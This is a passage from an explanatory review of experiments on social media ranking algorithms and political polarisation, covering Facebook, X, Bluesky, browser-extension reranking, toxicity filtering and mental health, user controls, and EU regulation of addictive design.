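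However, an effect can be too small to detect and still matter. Nyhan and co-authors could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, which is nearly six years of the American trend in polarisation. They would have missed an effect of 0.03 SD, like the one in the deactivation experiment. It would be odd if changing the order of posts on Facebook reduced polarisation more than leaving Facebook did.

The collaboration also hid political advertisements from some users before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. A Cato Institute summary describes the advertisements' effect on political outcomes as minimal at most.

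### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Meta's part in these studies has drawn criticism. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, took no money from Meta, and had an agreement that the company could not block their results. But they depended on Meta to provide the data and run the experiments. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an outside observer, called this "independence by permission".

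Bagchi and co-authors (2024) raised a more specific objection in a letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* After the election on 3 November 2020, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The experiment with chronological feeds ran from late September to late December, so its control group used this emergency ranking for much of the study. Bagchi and co-authors calculated that the changes had cut views of misinformation by about a quarter. They argued that readers of the original paper could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does. Guess and co-authors replied and stood by their findings.

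The experiment is still valid despite the emergency changes, because it randomly assigned users to either a chronological feed or the ranked feed that Facebook was running at the time. But the changes limit how far the results apply to an ordinary month. The objection is also mainly about misinformation and bears only indirectly on polarisation. If the emergency ranking made the control group's feed less hostile as well as more accurate, the experiment would have underestimated how much the usual ranking polarises people, but the letter did not show that the feed became less hostile.

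The objection mostly doesn't apply to the deactivation experiment, because Meta reactivated the accounts the day after the election. The experiment found only a small and uncertain effect on affective polarisation while Facebook's ranking was still closer to normal. The emergency changes are therefore a reason to trust the null results on polarisation somewhat less, but they probably don't hide a large effect.

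### Switching X's algorithm on

All of the experiments on Meta's feeds changed or removed the ranking for people who had used a ranked feed for years. Any lasting influence the algorithm had already had would therefore be present in both the treatment and control groups. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by also switching the algorithm on for people who were not using it.

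They could do so because X lets users choose between For You and Following, which in 2023 was a chronological feed. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023, without any help from X. About 76% were using For You and 24% were using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, whichever they had been using before, and paid them a few dollars to stick to it for an average of seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the surveys at the start and the end. This produced two separate experiments:

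**effect of switching on = chronological users moved to For You − chronological users who stayed**

**effect of switching off = For You users moved to the chronological feed − For You users who stayed**

The table gives the results in standard deviations (SD). For opinions, positive numbers mean a shift in a conservative direction, or towards Russia's position on the war in Ukraine.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
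|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No clear change |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | No clear change |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 | No clear change |
| All of these opinions combined | +0.12 | No clear change |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No clear change | No clear change |

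Of the people who stayed on the chronological feed, 19.6% thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to For You. The share without a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was also higher among those who switched, at 40.9% compared with 33.4%. These differences seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions barely changed. However, the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

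The estimates for switching on the algorithm are less precise than one would expect from the size of the study, because only 1,206 participants began on the chronological feed. The 95% confidence interval for all the opinions combined runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be a third of the estimate or nearly twice as large. The researchers also asked about these opinions only at the end, so they could not check that the two groups started with similar views, as random assignment should have ensured. They did confirm that the groups matched in age, party and other respects.

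The switching-off experiment had 3,759 participants, about three times as many, and would very probably have detected an effect as large as 0.12 SD. A lack of data therefore doesn't explain why it found no effect.

### What the algorithm showed people

Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. A language model then classified 268,532 posts from each type of feed by their politics and the kind of account that wrote them.

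Posts in the For You feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations accounted for 11.3% of posts in For You, compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed. The shares were higher in For You for political activists (27.3% compared with 21.5%) and entertainment accounts (51.6% compared with 42.4%). The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) quotes Hodler as finding it "shocking" that the algorithm promoted activists' simplistic statements over good journalism.

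The shift towards conservative content was smaller. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. The sample had about twice as many Democrats as Republicans, so liberal posts were roughly twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds. For You made the mix somewhat more conservative, but Democrats still saw mostly liberal politics there.

X may not have intended this result. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promotes whatever gets a reaction, and that in the United States in 2023 this happened to be conservative content. If he is right, the same algorithm could push opinion to the left in another country or year. Gauthier and colleagues say that an algorithm's effects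 also depend on its owner's preferences. Their data can't separate these explanations, because either could produce the same feed.

### Why switching off may change nothing

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Suppose Ruth, who has always used the chronological feed, switches to For You for the summer. It shows her a conservative activist who is funny about city politics, and she follows him. If she switches back in September, the algorithm's new suggestions will stop, but she will still see his posts because she still follows him.

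The researchers looked for this pattern in the accounts that participants followed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to For You came to follow more conservative activists, by 0.18 SD, but no more or fewer liberal accounts. If they had returned to the chronological feed, posts from conservative accounts would have been about 60% more common there than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched, a difference that did not exist before the experiment. Among people who had started on For You, switching to the chronological feed did not change the kinds of accounts they followed.

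This would also explain the null results for chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. The participants had used Meta's algorithmic feeds for years, and they kept the friends and pages they had found through them. An experiment that switches off an algorithm measures its current effect and can miss lasting effects of earlier exposure.

The explanation has gaps, however. None of the participants switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers had to compare two different groups of people to infer that its effect on opinions lasts after it is switched off. They also did not randomise which accounts people followed, so they can't show that the new accounts, rather than the rest of the For You feed, changed people's opinions. The data on followed accounts cover only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed, and the data on their later feeds cover even fewer.

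A rival explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. For You is the default, so everyone on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Perhaps such people react more strongly to political posts, and the algorithm would have had little effect on other users even when they first encountered it.

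Gauthier and colleagues tested this by reweighting each group to match the other on the characteristics they had measured, and the results barely changed. That makes age, education and news habits unlikely explanations. It doesn't rule out traits they had not measured, and they give the desire for control as an example. Someone who dislikes having an algorithm choose for them might respond to one differently from someone who has never thought about it. A better test would randomly assign new users to one feed or the other when they join, before they can choose one themselves, then swap some of them months later.

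Both explanations are consistent with the main result, that seven weeks of X's algorithm changed the opinions of people who had chosen the chronological feed. The dispute is over whether the algorithm had already changed the opinions of the other three-quarters of users.

### A change in opinions is not polarisation

A feed can change people's political opinions without polarising them. If every American moved the same distance to the right on immigration, the average opinion would change, but Democrats and Republicans would be as far apart as before. They might not dislike each other any more, either. According to Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right?*, people who switched to the For You feed were no more likely to identify as Republicans, and their dislike of Democrats did not grow.

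The polarisation result is also more precise than the opinion results, because the researchers asked about parties before and after the seven weeks and could adjust for each person's starting point. Switching the algorithm on changed their combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation by −0.004 SD. The study is therefore good evidence that a ranking algorithm can influence what people think about current events, and evidence against the claim that using one for a couple of months makes them hate the other side.

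It could still have increased ideological polarisation. If Republicans and independents moved to the right while Democrats stayed where they were, the parties' supporters would end up slightly further apart on policy. The results show some sign of this pattern, but the study had too few participants to establish it.

Feelings about the parties may also take longer to change than opinions about the news. Someone who comes to see the investigations into Trump as a political attack may eventually think worse of the party she blames for them. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are too rigid to change much in a short period, and a seven-week experiment can't show whether they change over several years.

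But these feelings are not completely fixed, since other researchers changed affective polarisation on X by moving hostile posts up or down the feed. X's own ranking is less targeted, and in Milli and colleagues' comparison of feeds it added only about three tweets hostile to the other side in every hundred. That may be too few to show up in thermometer ratings within two months, particularly among people who already saw plenty of hostility from the accounts they had chosen.

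## What happens when feeds are reranked to show less hostility?

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram changed the order or sources of posts regardless of what they said. A more direct test is to find the hostile posts in someone's feed and move them. Researchers can now do this without a platform's help, with a browser extension (a small program added to a web browser) and a language model that identifies hostile posts.

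### How an extension reorders a feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in November 2025, used this method on X:

1. A participant opens the For You feed, and X sends a batch of posts to the browser.
2. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears and passes it to the researchers' server.
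3. Software picks out the political posts, and a language model counts how many of eight attitudes each one expresses.
4. The server moves posts that express at least four of the attitudes further down, and the extension displays the new order.

The eight attitudes are partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, social distrust, social distance, and biased judgment of politicised facts. If a user wrote only that the other party's voters were traitors, the post would probably count as expressing one attitude and keep its place in the feed. If the user added that nobody should trust those voters, befriend them or work with their representatives, the post would count as expressing four and move down.

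The extension delayed the feed by about three seconds when someone first opened it, including for people whose feeds stayed the same. It can't change X's phone app, and it can rearrange only the posts that X has already sent, so the researchers had to insert posts from other participants' feeds to show some people more hostility.

### Ten days on X

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel experiments, which 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed. One reduced hostile posts (727 people) and the other added them (529 people), each with its own control group. The researchers accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. Feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days, and the reranking ran for the next seven. Before the reranking began, about a tenth of the posts participants saw counted as hostile.

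| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

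The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so it is unlikely that many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment, which suggests they faded quickly.

The thermometer results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-degree rise runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Oddly, removing nearly all the hostile posts changed ratings about as much as adding a quarter more, though in the opposite direction. Either a few extra hostile posts have a large effect, or the estimates are too rough to show how the effect varies with the number of hostile posts.

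A preprint of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports no significant change in time spent on X, visits, likes or reposts. Reranking could still cost a company money. People reposted 1.07% of posts when the researchers added hostile ones and 0.52% when they did not. In a sample of this size, the difference could be due to chance, but a real difference that large would matter to a company.

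Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, thinks the study appears to contradict the null results from Facebook and Instagram. Walter Quattrociocchi's reading, quoted on the same page, is more convincing. He says that changing how much animosity people see has a measurable effect, while changing the political slant of what they see often does little.

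### Ranking for approval from both sides

Moving hostile posts down leaves open what should take their place. Bridging-based ranking favours content that people on both sides of a divide value. Engagement-based ranking adds up reactions, so the enthusiasm of one side can carry a post to the top. One version of bridging uses the less enthusiastic side's opinion instead:

**bridging score = the lower of (Democrats' score, Republicans' score)**

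With invented scores from 1 to 5, the two methods treat these posts differently:

| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mockery of a Republican senator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mockery of a Democratic governor | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| How a town reopened its hospital | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three posts have the same average, but only the hospital story has a bridging score above 1. X's Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts, relies on a similar idea. The method may also demote an accurate report of corruption in one party, along with the mockery, if that party's supporters respond badly to it.

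### Five algorithms on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested bridging and several alternatives on a much larger scale. They held a competition for ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two algorithms of their own. Their extension worked on Facebook, X and Reddit and could insert and delete posts as well as move them. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five algorithms or to the platforms' usual ranking. The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025.

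| Algorithm | What it did | Change in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties | Lower, not significant |
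| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

Diverse Approval ranked posts by the lower of two scores, which GPT-4o-mini generated for an imagined average Democrat and an imagined average Republican. The team did not systematically check those scores against real people's opinions, so Diverse Approval's weak result may be due more to inaccurate scores than to a weakness in bridging.

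With all five algorithms combined, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this to the 2.1 degrees on X, but that figure measures only extra warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 degrees also includes some cooling toward people's own party.

The result is statistically significant, but not by a wide margin. The team preregistered ten primary outcomes, and testing that many at the usual threshold produces, on average, one false positive in every two experiments. The estimated effects of all five algorithms were in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems because the researchers compared them all with the same control group. The experiment also doesn't establish that moving toxic posts down was essential, since the two versions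 of Uprank Bridging did not differ significantly from each other.

Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence and well-being did not detectably change. Knowledge of the news did not detectably change either, even with Add News.

With reranked feeds, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The increase on X is surprising if its ranking was already maximising the time people spent there. Diverse Approval was the exception, as it reduced time on X and had no clear effect on the other two platforms.

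Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD on an index of whether they had felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen things that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Add News (−0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064 SD) accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but it may be because news can be depressing and both algorithms replaced posts users might have cared about with posts from unfamiliar accounts. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks more promising, since it reduced polarisation without significantly worsening users' experiences.

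### Turning down the loudest accounts

Another approach is to limit the reach of the few people who post the most. A team led by William Brady tested this on Bluesky, a platform similar to X that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the researchers assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one used a "diversified extremity" algorithm that ranked posts from very frequent posters lower.

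Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The researchers wrote the algorithm themselves, so they knew exactly what they were testing, unlike anyone studying X's own ranking. However, their algorithm only imitates those of the large platforms.

The diversified feed showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The chronological feed also reduced contentious posts, so it is less clear how much the new algorithm improves on showing the newest posts first.

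It is also unclear why toxicity fell. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady said that the algorithm involved no "top-down decision about content itself" and only reduced the influence of extreme users. According to Northwestern's account, however, the algorithm also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If so, part of the fall came directly from showing fewer toxic posts, and we can't tell how much came from reducing extreme users' influence.

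The engagement-based feed made people think that others in their network were more hostile to the other party, but it did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. It also made them worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, though the two accounts differ on the direction of the error. Kellogg Insight reports that users thought their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it was. Brady suggests that they had seen other people object to toxic posts and concluded that most people disapproved.

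A calmer feed can also mislead people. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. A bridging algorithm reduced moral and emotional political posts, but it also led people to underestimate how common some of those posts were. Bluesky's users lean left, and neither set of experiments shows that people came to like the other party more.

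### Hiding toxic posts can make people feel worse

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD, even though removing hostile posts should improve mental health if they make people angry and sad while they scroll.

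The main analysis covers 664 American desktop users, some of whom took part during the 2024 election campaign and others in summer 2025. The filter hid anything that software predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic. This reduced the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%. Everyone answered standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression before and after the six weeks.

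On average, anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression by 1.0 point on a 27-point scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12.1 percentage points relative to the control group. This is a large increase, since about 31% of participants had symptoms at that level at the start, but the cutoff is used for screening, not diagnosis. Six weeks later, symptoms were still 0.13 standard deviations higher, although fewer people answered that survey.

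The harm seems to have come from losing toxic posts in particular, rather than from losing posts in general. The researchers hid a similar share of posts at random from half of the control group, and those people's symptoms did not rise compared with those of people whose feeds stayed intact.

Loneliness is the most likely explanation. It rose by 0.34 SD, the largest effect on any possible cause the researchers measured. Suppose Ruth's friends are furious at a landlord who put a family's furniture out in the snow, and some swear about him. If a filter hides their comments, she sees less abuse but also misses what her friends are upset about, and she may feel that she is the only one who cares.

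Other results fit this explanation. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances rather than public figures and organisations. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics more than friendships. On each platform, between 37% and 48% of toxic political posts favoured the user's own party and only 9% to 15% favoured the other, so the filter often hid posts from the user's own side.

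The evidence for loneliness as a cause is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. Only participants in the second wave, about 170 people, answered the loneliness questions both before and after the six weeks. Adding the first wave's later answers lowered the estimate to 0.21 SD. The researchers also did not randomly assign participants' friends or choice of platform, so people with more acquaintances in their feeds may differ in other ways. The evidence for a second possible cause, that people feel less virtuous when they no longer see others behaving badly, was not statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes.

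The main finding also needs replicating. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD, and fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled remained in the main analysis, although the filter did not make people more likely to drop out. Leaving Facebook, which also removes toxic posts, slightly improved well-being in two earlier experiments. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think leaving a platform may have other benefits, such as fewer unflattering comparisons with other people, that outweigh the loss of connection.

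Someone can be calmer while scrolling and lonelier after six weeks, so the finding is compatible with the fall in anger and sadness on X. Reranking leaves a friend's angry post further down the feed, where Ruth may still find it, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being from their five algorithms combined. Moving posts may therefore be safer than hiding them, but nobody has compared the two directly.

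Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes, and they don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating. They suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to view them, or treating posts from acquaintances more leniently than those from influencers and institutions.

### How to read small effects

The gap between Americans' ratings of the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so narrowing it by 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of growth. Several years of reranking may not reverse the whole trend, because the effect seems to be a single shift rather than one that grows each month. By the final survey in January, the algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had been running for three to four months, yet their combined effect was no larger than that of one week of reranking on X, though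 the algorithms and measures differed. Neither experiment shows how long the shift would last if the feed went back to normal.

A platform could probably achieve more than an extension can, because the extensions did nothing on phones, where most social media use takes place. If half of someone's scrolling is on a phone and the effect is proportional to how much of their feed changes, changing the whole feed would double the effect. However, the unequal doses in the X experiment are a reason to doubt that the effect is proportional.

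An extension also doesn't change what anyone writes. If a platform demoted hostility in everyone's feed, hostile posts would reach fewer people, and the people who write them would have a reason to write differently, as one Polish party said it did after Facebook changed its ranking. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefit. But people could learn to express the same contempt in language that the software rates as thoughtful, which would reduce the benefit.

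The setting may have made the effects larger than they would usually be. Both experiments took place around a presidential election, and the one on X excluded people who saw little political content. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith quotes the political scientists Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok". None of these experiments included TikTok, Instagram or YouTube.

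### Who decides which attitudes to promote?

Every ranking promotes some attitudes over others. Twitter's 2023 formula helped people who started arguments, whether or not anyone at the company wanted that. Reranking for less hostility is different because someone deliberately chooses which attitudes to promote, and those choices are open to dispute.

Several of the eight attitudes that count against a post in the X experiment require political judgment. To detect support for an undemocratic candidate, a language model has to classify candidates as democratic or undemocratic. Opposition to cooperation between the parties is another of the eight, even though refusing to compromise can be reasonable when one party is proposing something terrible. The experiment had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans, but that doesn't show that the software applied the same standard to posts from both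 sides.

Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team moved posts down the feed instead of removing them because of concerns about censorship. A user who scrolls far enough can still find a demoted post, and its author can still share a link to it. But the reranking cut exposure to these posts by 91%, so for most readers it differed little from removal.

Stray and colleagues say they want to make political conflict constructive, not eliminate it. Their participants had agreed to take part in research. A company that reranked all its users' feeds to change how they felt about a political party would need some other justification, even if the change was for the better.

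Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that both sides approve of. No official has to rule on the posts' content, but someone still has to choose the sides. In the United States the two parties are an obvious choice. In India, a ranking that required approval from both Hindus and Muslims could bury a Muslim user's complaint about abuse if enough Hindu users disliked reading it.

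## Can settings, tools and laws give users back control?

A platform could let its users choose which attitudes it promotes instead of choosing for them. Most platforms already offer some controls, such as time limits, buttons for rejecting posts and alternative feeds. These help only if people know about them, use them, and see or do something different as a result.

### Time limits

In the 2020 experiment on self-control, adults who could set limits that were hard to override used social media 16% less. Platforms usually offer weaker limits. In 2023, TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, but they can enter a passcode to continue. According to internal documents from a Kentucky lawsuit, which NPR described in 2024, the limit cut teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

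The comparison is imperfect because the adults chose their own limits, whereas TikTok set the teenagers'. Still, a limit that users can dismiss in seconds evidently does little for people who never asked for it. Even a strict limit doesn't change what the feed shows, so someone who scrolls for less time sees fewer furious posts in total but just as many per minute.

### Does "not interested" work?

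In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested how well YouTube's feedback buttons prevent unwanted recommendations. Its 22,722 volunteers installed an extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. The researchers randomly varied which signal the button sent to YouTube, and for some people it sent none. Compared with sending nothing, the "don't recommend channel" signal prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "not interested" prevented only 11%.

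Liu, Wu and Resnick got a much better result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). Their automated accounts watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly pressed "not interested" when YouTube recommended more. This removed 88% of those recommendations from the homepage but had little effect on the suggestions next to each video. Perhaps the button works for someone who presses it constantly and stops watching the topic, which few people do. In an accompanying survey, 44% of American YouTube users didn't know the button existed.

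TikTok's "not interested" button has drawn regulators' attention. Loupia (2026), in *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes »*, reports that TikTok can keep recommending weight-loss videos to someone who has pressed the button under one.

### Choosing another feed

A chronological feed changes more of what people see. It contained less anger on Twitter and reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, but had no detectable effect on polarisation.

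Few people choose a chronological feed. In a 2023 experiment on X, only about 24% of participants had chosen one beforehand, though the rest may just have kept the default.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. This version does not have to be chronological. When the rule took effect in 2023, TikTok said that users who turned off personalisation would see videos popular in their area and around the world. Such a feed can still favour whatever gets the most engagement, so the rule restricts personalisation more than engagement-based ranking.

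The law also lets platforms keep the profiled feed as the default. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to that feed after they had chosen another. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and to save the user's selection. If an app resets a setting every time someone closes the app, low use of that setting is weak evidence of what people want.

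### Describing a feed in words

Language models allow more flexible control. *Bonsai*, a 2025 study by Malki and colleagues, let 15 Bluesky users describe in ordinary language what they wanted to see. The software turned each description into a plan for finding, filtering and ranking posts, and users could inspect and edit the plan. Participants found new material and filtered out toxic or irrelevant posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to.

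The study had 15 volunteers, so it can show that the idea works for some people, but not how many would make the effort to use it. A feed that users describe for themselves could also contain more angry posts than an ordinary one. When researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, attacks on the other party were almost as common as under Twitter's own ranking. Giving people more control addresses the criticism that feeds undermine their autonomy, but it may not reduce outrage.

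### Pulling and pushing

*Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) proposes a way to measure how much "attentional agency" a platform gives someone, meaning the ability to allocate attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions. Users "pull" information when the platform shows them what they value, while advertisers, influencers and other "advocates" "push" information when the platform shows users what the advocates want them to see.

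In their model, posts near the top of a feed get more attention, so the value of a feed depends on its order:

**value to the user = sum over positions of (attention to the position × value of the post there)**

They calculate the advocate's value in the same way. The platform then picks the order that maximises a weighted total, where λ is the weight it gives to the user:

**λ × value to the user + (1 − λ) × value to the advocate**

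Pull is the value the user gets divided by the most value the platform could have given her. Push is the value the advocate gets divided by the most value the platform could have given the advocate. Both range from 0 to 1.

Suppose Ruth's feed has two places, and the second gets half as much attention as the first. Her brother's news is worth 8 to her and nothing to a clothes shop. The shop's advertisement for a jacket is worth 2 to her and 6 to the shop.

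| Order | Value to Ruth | Value to the shop | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother's news first | 8 + 1 = 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Jacket first | 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 | 0.67 | 1 |

The platform will put the jacket first if λ is below one half. Pushing doesn't necessarily hurt Ruth, though. If she wanted a jacket more than news of her brother, the same ranking would suit both her and the shop, and pull and push would both be 1.

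The measure has a serious weakness, which Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge. It relies on revealed preference, which treats what people choose as what they want, so a feed full of arguments that Ruth can't resist could score a pull of 1 even though she regrets reading them.

The distinction is still useful for comparing controls. A user who types a search tells the platform what she wants, while one who refreshes a feed leaves the platform to guess. Letting her describe the feed she wants brings her closer to searching. A chronological feed stops the platform from choosing the order, but an account can still take up more of the feed by posting often, as news organisations did in the Twitter study.

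### What the law targets

Legal measures mostly address compulsive use, particularly by minors, and several also concern mental health:

| Measure | Whom it covers | Charge it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| DSA duty to offer a feed without profiling | Users of the largest platforms in the EU | Autonomy |
| DSA cases against TikTok and Meta | All users, with emphasis on minors | Time and compulsive use |
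| Proposed EU Digital Fairness Act | Consumers of all ages | Time and autonomy |
| Proposed EU KIDS Act | Minors | Time and compulsive use |
| Los Angeles jury verdict | One woman who began using the platforms as a child | Compulsive use |
| New York and California feed laws | Under-18s | Time and compulsive use |

### Europe's cases against TikTok and Meta

The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached them. It objected that infinite scroll keeps rewarding users with new videos and can put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission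 also objected to infinite scroll and autoplay on Instagram and Facebook (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

A further finding on 6 November concerned the ranking itself, not just the interface. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* argues that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more TikTok recommends it. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin's (2026) *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* reports that, according to officials, EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

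The Commission calls this a "rabbit hole", but it objects to repetition, whereas researchers studying YouTube looked for a drift towards extremes. Watching one sad video after another may harm a teenager even if the videos don't become more extreme.

The Commission also has less to prove than a scientist would. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok is accused of failing to assess the risk adequately and failing to reduce it. Neither allegation requires proof that TikTok made a particular person ill. Graff similarly holds that exposing people to a predictable risk can wrong them even if no harm follows.

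These findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond, and a final decision could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

### An off switch for adults

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

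Consumer law traditionally protects decisions about buying things. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service is also a "transactional decision". An hour of scrolling could therefore count even if the user spends no money.

Article 17 of the proposal mostly requires companies to let users turn off features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks, which reward people for coming back every day. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this leaves users to protect themselves. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Yet 58%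 of the people who supported action on addictive design in its consultation wanted the features to be opt-in.

That figure comes from people who already wanted new rules, so it doesn't show what most Europeans think. Her worry about weak effects is better founded. If 24% of people used the off switch, the same share that chose X's chronological feed, and each spent 16% less time on the platform, total use would fall by less than 4%. The benefit could be larger if the people who struggle most use the switch, but they may also be the least likely to look for it.

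She also fears that companies will make the controls so tedious that users blame the law, as happened with cookie banners. Turning the features off by default would avoid some of this, and that is hard to call paternalistic, since anyone who likes autoplay could turn it back on.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would apply 12 months after entering into force and allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

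### Stricter limits for children

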